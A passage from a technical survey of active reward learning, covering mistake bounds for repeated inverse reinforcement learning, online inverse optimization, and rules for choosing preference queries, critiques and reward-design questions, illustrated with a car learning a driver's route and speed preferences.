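About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the active rule often chose them. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, the simulated expert wanders evenly, which shows that no reachable cell is better than the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes give no information, and they counted their rule's tendency to avoid them as an advantage. How useful such mazes are depends on how the person behaves when there is nothing to gain. A real person who sees that every goal is walled off might stand still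 or give up instead of wandering for 100 steps, and a learner that assumes wandering could then infer that the person likes the cell where they stopped.

Villin and colleagues tested only with simulated experts who matched the assumed model exactly, in environments small enough to list every state in a table. Their active rule adds little computation because it reuses policies the learner has already calculated, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule requires solving many new planning problems in each round. But the learner still needs an optimal policy for every candidate environment. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose a neural network that learns the features, with the curvature calculated only for its last layer. They have not tested this, so the evidence from continuous control still comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, where choosing environments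 at random often worked just as well.

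## Learning from a stream of tasks that the learner does not choose

A learner often cannot choose its tasks. A car, for example, has to use whatever roads are open, and it cannot have a street closed to learn more about its driver. Amin and colleagues also study this situation, and they give the learner the more modest goal of surprising the person as few times as possible, rather than identifying the person's reward.

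### A demonstration only after a costly mistake

As before, the person's own reward $\theta$ stays the same and each task adds a known reward $R$. In repeated IRL, each round runs as follows:

1. A task arrives, and the learner sees its environment and its $R$. The tasks can come in any order, even one designed to catch the learner out.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The person compares the proposal with what they would have done. If it loses no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they accept it and the learner hears nothing more.
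4. If it loses more than $\varepsilon$, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy for the task.

Every demonstration therefore concerns an ambiguity that has already changed an action and caused a loss above $\varepsilon$. The designer doesn't have to predict future tasks, because the tasks reveal which ambiguities matter as they arrive. The driver doesn't have to show how much they dislike the school street until roadworks lead the car to choose the wrong route.

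The protocol reduces the number of demonstrations, but the person still has to judge every proposal. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the person only has to answer yes or no. If the learner guesses right by luck, the person accepts the proposal and the learner finds out nothing about the rewards that would have made it wrong, so the ambiguity remains.

### Cutting through the centre

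The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the rewards it still considers possible. Let $x$ list the occupancies of the proposed policy and $x^*$ those of the demonstrated one. The ellipsoid starts as the smallest one that contains every reward in the allowed range. In each task, the algorithm

1. takes the centre $c$ of the ellipsoid as its estimate of $\theta$ and proposes the best policy for $c+R$;
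2. leaves the ellipsoid alone if the person accepts;
3. otherwise cuts the ellipsoid in half through $c$ and keeps the half where $(\theta-c)^\top(x^*-x)\ge 0$;
4. encloses that half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose centre becomes the new estimate.

With two unknown rewards, the ellipsoid is an ellipse. Let $\theta_1$ be the driver's reward for taking the school route and $\theta_2$ the reward for taking a toll bridge, both relative to the ring road and both between −1 and 1. With $\theta_1$ on the horizontal axis and $\theta_2$ on the vertical axis, the possible rewards fill a square. The first ellipse is the circle through the square's corners, with a radius of 1.41. Its centre is at zero, so the car begins by assuming that the driver likes all three routes equally. The true values are $\theta_1=-0.55$ and $\theta_2=0.3$, and the tolerance is 0.1.

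On the first morning the bridge is closed, and light traffic gives the school route a task reward of 0.2. The car proposes that route. It is worth $0.2-0.55=-0.35$ to the driver, so the driver objects and demonstrates the ring road. The car draws a vertical line through the centre of the circle and discards the right half, which contains the rewards under which the driver likes the school route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for the ellipse that encloses the remaining half. Its centre is at −0.47 for the school and still at 0 for the bridge. It is 1.89 wide and 3.27 tall, with 77% of the circle's area. The ellipse extends to the right of the line, so it readmits some of the discarded rewards, but the car only has to store a centre and a shape, however many corrections it receives.

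On a later morning the school route has a task reward of 0.5. The car now values it at $0.5-0.47=0.03$ and proposes it again. The true value is −0.05, so the car is wrong, but by less than the tolerance. The driver therefore does not correct it, and the ellipse does not change. While the bridge remains closed, the car's estimate for the bridge stays at 0, and the driver spends no time correcting that estimate.

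### A limit on the number of mistakes

Amin and colleagues prove that with $d$ unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, where the logarithm is natural. The proof compares how fast the ellipsoid shrinks with how small it can get.

After a mistake, the demonstrated policy is better than the proposal by more than $\varepsilon$ under the true reward, so $(\theta+R)^\top(x^*-x)>\varepsilon$. But the learner chose its proposal as the best one for its own estimate, so $(c+R)^\top(x^*-x)\le 0$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward and leaves

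$$(\theta-c)^\top(x^*-x)>\varepsilon.$$

The algorithm therefore always keeps the half that contains the true reward. The occupancies of each policy add up to at most 1, so changing every entry of $\theta$ by less than $\varepsilon/2$ changes the left side by less than $\varepsilon$, and no cut can remove a reward that close to the true one. Even if the true reward lies in a corner of the allowed range, the algorithm always keeps a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$.

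Each cut and enclosure multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, a standard result about ellipsoids. With ten unknown rewards, every mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius $\sqrt d$, and its volume cannot fall below that of the surviving ball. Counting the cuts that fit between these two volumes gives the bound.

For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. Halving the tolerance adds about 152 mistakes, while doubling the number of unknown rewards roughly quadruples the limit, to about 4,360. The limit does not depend on the number of tasks or the number of available policies.

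The number of states need not matter either, if the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. But for their proof to apply, Amin and colleagues divide the features by $d$, which shrinks every loss by the same factor. With ten features, the designer has to set $\varepsilon=0.01$ to catch losses of 0.1 on the original scale, and the limit rises to about 1,571.

These figures are for the worst possible sequence of tasks. If the same task comes up every day, the learner makes at most one mistake and copies the demonstration from then on.

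### What the worst sequence looks like

In the worst case, any algorithm makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. To prove this, Amin and colleagues imagine an adversary who sets tasks in which the learner chooses between one unit of a single feature and nothing. The person's reward for each feature is a random number between −1 and 1. The adversary sets the task reward so that, given everything the learner has seen, taking the feature is as likely to be right as wrong. Any learner then errs about half the time, and each answer halves the remaining range for that feature. After one pass through all the features, the learner has made about $d/2$ mistakes. The adversary then moves the task rewards to the midpoints of the new ranges and repeats the pass, until the ranges are so narrow that no mistake loses more than $\varepsilon$ in reward.

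These are the decisions a learner would choose for its own binary search, except that the adversary lets it test only one feature at a time. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof shows only that an adversary can force about five mistakes, far below the upper limit of 1,065.

### Few mistakes without knowing the reward

A long run without mistakes may mean only that no recent task has tested what the learner doesn't know, such as the driver's view of the closed bridge. Amin and colleagues prove that if no conceivable task could cause another mistake, however the learner broke ties, then its estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward in every entry. But a learner that cannot choose its tasks has no way to make this condition hold.

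They also consider an intermediate case, where the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the task reward. What it can then learn depends on how much the available policies differ. If every route includes the same stretch of road, no task reward can reveal what the driver thinks of that stretch. Amin and colleagues measure the variety with a diversity score, $\mathrm{spread}(X)$. To calculate it, they put the occupancies of the $K$ available policies in the columns of a table $X$, subtract the average column from each, and take the $d$-th largest singular value of the result. This value is small if there is some direction in which the policies hardly differ. Their Theorem 4 states that after on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ tasks, the error in every entry can be at most

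$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\mathrm{spread}(X)}.$$

With the ring road, the school route and the bridge as three separate options, the score is 0.58, and a tolerance of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.17. If the bridge makes up only a tenth of the route that crosses it, and the rest of that route is neutral, the score falls to 0.07 and the limit on the error rises to 1.4, which is useless because an estimate of 0 could never be off by more than 1. The number of policies can also be very large, but a designer can apply the formula to a small set of very different policies.

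The theorem doesn't provide a ready-made procedure. Its proof sets the task reward to $-c$, so that all policies look equally good to the learner, and then assumes that the learner happens to pick one that the person finds costly. A learner can't know which policy that is.

### When the person shows one trajectory

So far the person has judged and demonstrated whole policies. In practice, the person usually sees the learner act once and responds by demonstrating a single trajectory. A single trajectory can go well or badly by luck, so Amin and colleagues have the person judge each action instead. An action is a mistake if it is worse than the best available action by more than $\varepsilon$.

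The person then demonstrates from the state where the mistake happened. If they started again from the beginning, they might never reach that state, and the learner would learn nothing about the problem from the demonstration. Their single trajectory could also turn out worse than the learner's.

One trajectory is only a noisy sample of the person's policy, so a cut based on it could remove the true reward. The algorithm therefore averages a batch of demonstrations before each cut. The limit on mistakes rises to the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the tolerance now quadruples it. The estimate doesn't change while a batch fills up, so if the same task keeps returning, the learner can repeat its mistake and the person has to correct it each time.

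This removes much of the algorithm's appeal. Belogolovsky and colleagues extend the ellipsoid algorithm to rewards that vary with a known context, such as a patient's age and weight, and compare it with methods that adjust the estimate a little after each demonstration. When each demonstration is a complete policy, the ellipsoid method needs far fewer demonstrations than the others as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks. When each is a single trajectory, all the methods need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. They add that the ellipsoid method cannot be extended to neural networks, while some of the others can.

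### Learning without a verdict on each proposal

The limit on mistakes assumes that the person notices every loss above $\varepsilon$. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. But a driver who doesn't notice that a route is dangerous is still in danger, and the car will propose the route again because the driver didn't object.

Later work does not require the person's verdict. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) starts from the example of a navigation service that recommends a route and then sees which one the user drives. This feedback takes no effort from the user, but it never shows how bad the recommendation was. The goal is to keep the total loss over all tasks small, which is stricter in one respect than limiting the number of mistakes. The ellipsoid algorithm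 can lose just under 0.1 on every task without any of these losses counting as a mistake, and over a million tasks they add up to nearly 100,000.

Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, prove that a learner that acts on the centre of the feasible set and updates after every choice can lose a significant amount in every round and still learn nothing meaningful. Their method encloses the feasible set in a simpler shape and skips the update when its decision was nearly optimal. Its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, as it does for one of Gollapudi and colleagues' methods.

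In 2026 researchers found practical methods whose total loss stops growing. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) limits the total loss to a multiple of $d$, with a proof that an AI system found and the researchers checked. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers the limit to a multiple of $\sqrt d$, the best possible rate, but its algorithm may take too long to run. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieves the same rate with an efficient algorithm.

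Cai's and Gupta's methods keep one estimate of the reward and a record of how much evidence they have in each direction. When the person's choice differs from the proposal, the estimate moves towards rewards that favour the choice, and it moves much further in directions with little evidence. In Cai and colleagues' method the record is permanent, so each entry has to be small. Gupta and colleagues delete an entry once the estimate has moved far from where it was when the entry was added, which allows larger entries and faster learning.

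In Amin and colleagues' setting, with rewards between −1 and 1, Gupta and colleagues' bound is 12.75 times $d$. With ten unknown rewards, the total loss is therefore at most about 128, however many tasks arrive. The learner can lose more than 0.1 on at most 1,275 of those tasks, which is close to the ellipsoid's limit of 1,065. But it can lose more than 0.01 on up to 12,750 tasks, compared with 1,571 for an ellipsoid with that tolerance. A designer therefore has reason to prefer the newer method for limiting total loss, and the ellipsoid for limiting the number of corrections at a strict tolerance.

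### Demonstrations that are not optimal

These arguments hold even if the person doesn't demonstrate the best policy. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof only requires the person's choice to be at least as good as the learner's proposal by the person's own standards. The ellipsoid proof also holds whenever the demonstration is better than the proposal by more than $\varepsilon$.

However, Cai and colleagues measure the loss against what the person did, not against the best option, so the learner has no measured loss if the user accepts every recommendation, even bad ones. Gollapudi and colleagues measure against the best option and find the problem much harder. If the learner recommends a single option, the user can always accept it, and the learner finds out nothing. With two recommendations and a number of options that grows exponentially with $d$, some sequences of tasks make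 any algorithm's total loss grow either exponentially with $d$ or in proportion to the number of tasks.

Sometimes the person does worse than the proposal. Cai and colleagues' method can tolerate this if the designer knows an upper limit $C$ on the total error in the feedback. The learner's loss is then on the order of $d+C$. If the errors exceed the limit, they can push the estimate so far off that it stays wrong even if all later feedback is correct. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that needs no such limit, but its loss bound also grows slowly with the number of tasks. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) removes that growth. If the person's own choices lose $D$ in total, the learner loses at most on the order of $\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt D$ more than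 the person does. So if the person keeps making errors at a steady rate, those errors add less and less per task to the learner's extra loss.

The person's reward may also drift or differ slightly between demonstrators. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove a limit on mistakes for this case, but it holds only when the variation is very small. With ten features, no context, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each weight may differ from its fixed value by at most 0.000125.

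### Missing features and unsafe mistakes

All these guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the driver cares about something not among them, such as low sun on an east-facing road, the corrections can contradict each other and the limits on mistakes no longer apply. A designer can guard against this by including many features, and Cai and colleagues show that doing so need not slow learning. A variant of their method has a total loss that depends only on the number of directions in which the person's choices and the proposals differ, so if those differences span only ten directions, a thousand features lead to no more loss than ten.

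A limit on mistakes also counts a slightly annoying route the same as a crash, and the mistakes can happen at any time. If the person reviews each proposal before the learner acts, a mistake only wastes the person's time. In Besbes and colleagues' medical example, a junior doctor follows the system's recommendation and a senior doctor reviews it afterwards, so the patient bears the consequences of a mistake.

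The ellipsoid algorithm does not prevent this, because it acts on the centre of the ellipsoid however large the ellipsoid is. On its first morning, the car proposed the school route while every reward in the square was still possible. It could first have checked whether the route would be very bad under any of those rewards and, if so, asked the driver before setting off. This rule would lead to more questions than the protocol requires, but the driver could answer them before any harm was done.

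## Choosing which behaviours to compare

People cannot demonstrate everything they want. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also find it hard to score a trajectory, but they can often say which of two they prefer. A learner can therefore ask them to compare two trajectories, including ones that nobody would choose to demonstrate.

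Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. The learner therefore has to pick its pairs well.

### A comparison as a cut

Most of this work assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum $R_\theta(\tau)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)$ lists known features of the trajectory and $\theta$ holds the person's unknown weights. A person who never makes mistakes prefers $\tau_A$ to $\tau_B$ when

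$$\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau_A)-\Phi(\tau_B)\big)\ge 0.$$

Suppose a passenger's reward gives weight $\theta_1$ to progress along the road and $\theta_2$ to the gap to other cars. Trajectory A has 3 units of progress and 1 unit of gap, and trajectory B has 1 and 2. A minus B is $(2,-1)$, so the passenger picks A if $2\theta_1\ge\theta_2$. With $\theta_1$ on the horizontal axis and $\theta_2$ on the vertical axis, choosing A rules out every reward above the line $\theta_2=2\theta_1$.

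The line passes through the origin, so error-free answers can be used to find the direction of $\theta$ but not its length. With two features, the direction is a single angle, and ten questions that each halve the remaining range would narrow it from 360° to about 0.35°. The ellipsoid algorithm makes the same kind of cut, but the incoming task determines where it can cut. Here the learner chooses, although it can only use differences between trajectories the robot can perform.

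If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the cut is soft. The probability of choosing A is

$$p(A\mid q,\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,\theta\cdot(\Phi(\tau_A)-\Phi(\tau_B))\big)},$$

so an answer makes the rewards on one side less likely without ruling them out, and it says little about rewards close to the line.

### Volume removal and the identical pair

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that is expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards. If $z$ is the answer, the score is

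$$\sum_z p(z\mid q,h)\,\big(1-p(z\mid q,h)\big).$$

The learner multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the probability that a person with that reward would give answer $z$. The products add up to $p(z\mid q,h)$, and the volume removed is the amount by which this sum falls short of 1. When answers are free of error, the volume removed is the total probability of the candidate rewards that the answer rules out. The score for two options is highest, at 0.5, when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

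In a simulated driving task, this rule reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not construct the trajectories themselves. But Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice also gets the highest possible score under the rule. The person can only answer at random, so each answer has a probability of one half under every reward. Every candidate reward loses half its weight, which counts as removing half the volume, but their relative probabilities stay the same and the learner learns nothing.

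Pairs of nearly identical behaviours cause the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that must learn its passenger's preferred merging speed, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph would halve the range if the answer were reliable, but few people could tell the difference. Suppose the passenger's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and preferred speeds, and $\beta=0.25$. A passenger who prefers 20 mph would then choose 24.9 only 62% of the time.

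| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 25 mph | 0.5 | 0 |
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| 22 or 28 mph | 0.5 | 0.84 |

All three questions split the passengers evenly, so volume removal scores them equally. Sadigh and colleagues give a bound on the number of questions, but Bıyık and colleagues note that a guarantee about this kind of volume is a poor guide to how much the learner learns.

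### Questions that the person can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, replaced volume with information gain about the reward, the score that Reward-EIG uses for demonstrations:

$$\mathrm{IG}_\theta(q)=H(z\mid q,h)-\mathbb E_{\theta\mid h}\big[H(z\mid q,\theta)\big].$$

The second term is the person's own uncertainty when answering, so a question scores well when the learner cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. A pair of identical behaviours scores zero, as the broken lift did. The score takes about as much computation as volume removal.

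Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with simulated people in four tasks: a simple mathematical system, driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. Both rules chose from 500,000 random pairs. Over 100 runs of each task, information gain always brought the learned weights closer to the true ones, on average, than volume removal did. Allowing the answer "about equal" helped volume removal considerably, because a pair of identical behaviours then no longer gets the top score, but information gain still did better.

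They also ran a study with 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the trajectory optimised for the reward learned by information gain. The simulations and the study agree, which makes this the best-supported result about comparisons.

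Both rules choose questions to learn the reward rather than to improve the decision. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues measured success by the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. That measure suits a method that learns weights, but it doesn't show how much an error in them would worsen decisions. Later work has kept the same aim but changed the model of the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, which can change from question to question, to describe a person who attends to some features and overlooks others. It still picks the question with the highest information gain about the weights.

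### Behaviours that would be costly to confuse

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) object that very different weights often lead to the same behaviour. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated driving task and worked out the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the losses from following the resulting paths clustered at a few values. Much of what a learner could discover about the weights would therefore not change how the car drives.

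Their rule looks for two plausible rewards that it would be costly to mistake for each other, then shows the person the best trajectory for each. Wilde and colleagues measure the mistake as a ratio of costs. Written with differences in reward, the rule is

$$\max_{\theta,\theta'}\;p(\theta\mid h)\,p(\theta'\mid h)\Big[R_\theta(\tau_\theta)-R_\theta(\tau_{\theta'})+R_{\theta'}(\tau_{\theta'})-R_{\theta'}(\tau_\theta)\Big],$$

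where $\tau_\theta$ is the best trajectory for $\theta$. The bracket adds the regret of acting on $\theta'$ when $\theta$ is true to the regret of the opposite mistake.

Suppose the car has narrowed the passenger's preferred merging speed to 24 mph (45% probability), 25 mph (45%) or 30 mph (10%). Merging at 24 when the passenger prefers 25, or the reverse, loses 1, so that pair scores $0.45\times0.45\times2\approx0.41$. The same mistake between 24 and 30 loses 36, which gives a score of $0.45\times0.1\times72=3.24$. This is the highest score of any pair, so the car asks the passenger to compare 24 with 30.

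Suppose a car can offer any two whole-number speeds from 20 to 30 and picks the pair that maximises information gain. It asks about 20 and 29 rather than 24 and 30, because the answer gives 0.58 bits instead of 0.46. But that answer mostly separates 24 from 25 and reduces the car's expected loss only from 2.95 to 2.20. Asking about 24 and 30 would reduce it to 0.25.

Some of that advantage comes from limiting the options rather than from the score. If the car could offer only 24, 25 or 30, information gain would also select 24 and 30. Maximum regret always shows trajectories that are best for some plausible reward, so its questions compare behaviours the car might choose.

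Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain over ten questions, using 200 simulated people in each of three tasks. With four driving features, the two rules produced equally good paths, although information gain gave more accurate estimates of the weights. With additional driving features, the loss under maximum regret was close to zero after eight questions in most runs. Under information gain, the median loss was still about 5% after ten questions, and the upper part of the range reached 20%. In the third task, a robot had to find its way around 18 areas that a person had marked as desirable or undesirable. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain still had a mean loss of about 15% after eight, although its median loss was zero. Both rules gave equally poor estimates of the weights in this task, so maximum regret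 improved only the robot's behaviour.

The questions were also easier, because two trajectories must differ a lot in value for confusing them to do much harm. In the four-feature task, the simulated person answered correctly with 94% probability, compared with 84% when questions were chosen by information gain. Wilde and colleagues did not test this on real people.

In the driving tasks, the candidate pairs were optimised paths for maximum regret and random paths for information gain. This difference could have favoured maximum regret, but Wilde and colleagues report that the results did not change when they used the optimised paths for information gain too.

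In the four-feature driving task, a learned reward's loss in the training situation predicted its loss in new traffic situations much better than the error in its weights did (correlations of 0.92 and 0.28). In the robot task, neither measure predicted loss in new situations. Each weight in that task applied to one area, so a robot could learn a good route between two places without learning anything about the areas on another route.

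### What separates the plausible policies

The maximum-regret rule asks people to compare complete trajectories. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the focus on the decision but allow other questions, such as ratings of single states or comparisons of short clips. Their method, IDRL, first draws reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set $\Pi_c$ of policies that might be optimal. It then takes two steps:

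$$\pi_1,\pi_2\in\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c}H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\mid h\big),\qquad q^*\in\arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,z\mid q,h\big).$$

$G(\pi)$ is the return, or value, of a policy $\pi$, and $I$ is the information that the answer gives about the difference in returns. IDRL finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then chooses the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

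In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for only a few steps, and two routes might be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. The robot can solve the task with ratings of those two foods instead of all four.

Anything that both policies collect equally often cancels when IDRL subtracts one return from the other. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and the robot is independently uncertain about each food's reward, with a variance of 1. The difference in returns then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this variance to 1, and an exact rating of the corn after that reduces it to 0. Rating the cherry instead leaves the variance at 2, although that rating would tell the robot just as much about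 the reward as a whole. When the posterior is Gaussian, IDRL can simply choose the question that leaves the smallest variance in the difference.

Using the difference in returns also keeps IDRL from asking about near-ties like the gravel path. But IDRL measures uncertainty about the size of the difference as well as its sign, so it could keep refining its estimate of a large difference after one policy is clearly better, unless it updates its set of candidate policies.

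The advantage was largest in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated clips of movement, and the figures show the regret after 20 ratings.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
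| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |

Information gain did no better here than random questions. It selected clips from the whole corridor for rating, while IDRL first selected clips near the start, then ones further along as the robot learned to walk or swim further. IDRL produced a much better policy, though its learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall. In a simpler driving task with comparisons of whole trajectories, IDRL did only slightly better than information gain.

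To achieve the improvement, IDRL with frequent updates ran for about 40 hours in the corridor, compared with two to three hours for the other methods. This is reasonable when the person's time is scarce and computing time for simulation is plentiful, as Lindner and colleagues assume.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, in which only the last layer of the reward model has a posterior. On eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it learned good policies faster on average. It clearly helped in some tasks but did worse than random questions in a few. They suspect that much of this variation came from which clips were available to compare. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives another way to maintain uncertainty about a neural reward model. The method trains the network on a few comparisons,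 finds the main directions in which the parameters moved, then keeps a Gaussian belief over only those directions and updates it after each answer.

### Rewards that amount to the same thing

Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward learned by IDRL may not work well in other environments, because IDRL chooses every question for the sake of one. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), let the designer state what the reward is for. The designer supplies a function $f(\theta,\theta')$ that is high when two rewards are alike in the respects that matter, and the learner asks

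$$\arg\max_q\;\sum_z\frac{\mathbb E_{\theta,\theta'\mid h}\big[p(z\mid q,\theta)\,p(z\mid q,\theta')\,f(\theta,\theta')\big]}{\mathbb E_{\theta''\mid h}\big[p(z\mid q,\theta'')\big]}.$$

Under this formula, the best question is the one after which two rewards drawn at random from the new posterior would be most alike on average. If all the remaining rewards are equivalent under $f$, further questions have no value, however much the weights still differ. The learner can compute each question's score from samples of the current posterior, without sampling again for every possible answer.

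For the passenger, a designer could set $f$ to minus the squared difference between two preferred speeds, where the squared difference is the loss from acting on the wrong one. The question about 24 and 30 mph then scores −0.51 and the question about 20 and 29 mph scores −4.40, so the car asks the first, which improves its decision more. If $f$ is instead the logarithm of the posterior probability, the formula becomes information gain about the reward. The choice of $f$ therefore determines whether the method picks questions to learn about the reward or to improve the decision.

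Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of $f$:

- whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons;
- the EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping and changes of scale;
- whether two rewards give similar Boltzmann probabilities to a set of trajectories.

The comparisons in the first version and the trajectories in the third should come from the environment where the system will be used. This lets the method account for the system's future tasks without needing an optimal policy for each candidate reward, which maximum regret requires.

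In one test, a simulated person compared movements of a robot arm feeding a patient, and the learned reward had to work for a different model of arm. In another test, 10 of 15 features were distributed differently in the target environment. A third test used comments from two online forums. In all three, the rewards learned with the new rules matched the true reward better than those learned with information gain, by up to 85%.

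Ellis and colleagues judged success by the same similarity measures that their rules optimise, and did not report how much the better match would improve a policy. The rule designed for a given measure also wasn't always the best on it. In the forum test, the rule based on predicted answers also did best on the measure that compares trajectory probabilities. They guarantee that asking one question at a time achieves at least about 63% of the possible improvement, but only if $f$ has a diminishing-returns property that common scores lack.

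### Marking the good and bad parts

It can be hard to choose between two long trajectories if each has good and bad stretches. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), instead show the person one trajectory and ask them to split it into good and bad segments. In their grids, an eight-step trajectory needed about two dividing points on average, which gave the learner labels for all eight actions.

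The ARC method assumes that the person labels an action good with the same probability that a Boltzmann-rational person would choose it, and bad otherwise. This assumption fits choices better than labels. If two actions are equally good and the others are much worse, the model predicts that the person will label each of the two good only half the time, although a careful person would label both good.

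ARC chooses trajectories whose labels should shift its posterior over rewards the most. It samples rewards from the posterior and takes candidate trajectories from the best policy for each, so that the person sees behaviour with a consistent aim. For each action, it estimates how far a good or a bad label would shift the posterior and weights each shift by the probability of that label. It then adds up the results along the trajectory, giving later steps less weight because their estimates depend on guesses about earlier labels.

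Cui and Niekum compared ARC with Active Sampling, which asked for demonstrated actions in eight separate states in each round. In 100 grids of 64 cells with 48 features, Active Sampling was ahead at first and ARC slowly caught up. When they counted effort instead of rounds, ARC was clearly better, because each round needed only a few dividing points. That result assumes that placing a dividing point takes as much effort as demonstrating one action, and the experiments could not test this on people because they used a simulated expert. ARC was much slower than ActiveVaR at choosing critiques because it samples the posterior again for both possible labels of every action.

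### Letting the designer choose between reward functions

A designer who writes a reward function by hand usually adjusts it until the system behaves well in a training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She wants low prices, but would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the assistant picks the \$7 non-stop flight, the best one available. But she has forgotten to include a penalty for overnight flights, and nothing in the training environment reminds her, so the assistant books an overnight flight she doesn't want the next time.

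Inverse reward design, an earlier method, treats the function Alice writes as evidence about her true reward. It assumes that she picks a function $w$ because of the behaviour it produces in training:

$$p(w\mid\theta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_w}[R_\theta(\tau)]\big),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the policy that results from $w$. But this shows only which behaviour Alice thinks is best. Mindermann and colleagues restrict her choice to a small set of functions, which the learner selects by information gain about the true reward. One question offers two functions that both ignore stopovers. One would buy a \$6 overnight flight and the other an \$8 daytime flight. Both are worse than the \$7 flight, so Alice's usual method of adjusting the weights would never have led her to compare them. She picks the function that buys the \$8 flight, which shows that avoiding the night matters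 more to her than the price difference.

Comparing worse options can reveal much more in total than only identifying the best one. If Alice chooses the best of 100 functions without error, her answer gives at most 6.6 bits of information. Enough pairwise comparisons could reveal her complete ranking, which contains up to 525 bits.

Mindermann and colleagues tested random sets of functions and found that the learner learned more from large sets at first, but small sets led to lower regret in new environments after as few as five questions. Choosing the sets by information gain did much better than choosing them at random. Building each set greedily, one function at a time, worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

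Another kind of question is the feature query, in which the learner fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, perhaps with sliders. Feature queries were effective even with one free weight per question. Questions about simple weighted sums were also enough to learn a true reward that included interactions between features. When the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward had no interactions, it became confident but still had high regret in new environments.

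Active inverse reward design tries to learn the reward itself. This made sense in these tests because the learner trained in one environment and then faced 100 new ones with other flights or rearranged objects, so a weight that made no difference in training could matter later. The designer was simulated, and its errors followed the assumed model. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, since changing that weight would not change behaviour there. Mindermann and colleagues suggest combining the method with choosing environments, as Amin and colleagues do.

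## Turning different kinds of feedback into evidence about one reward

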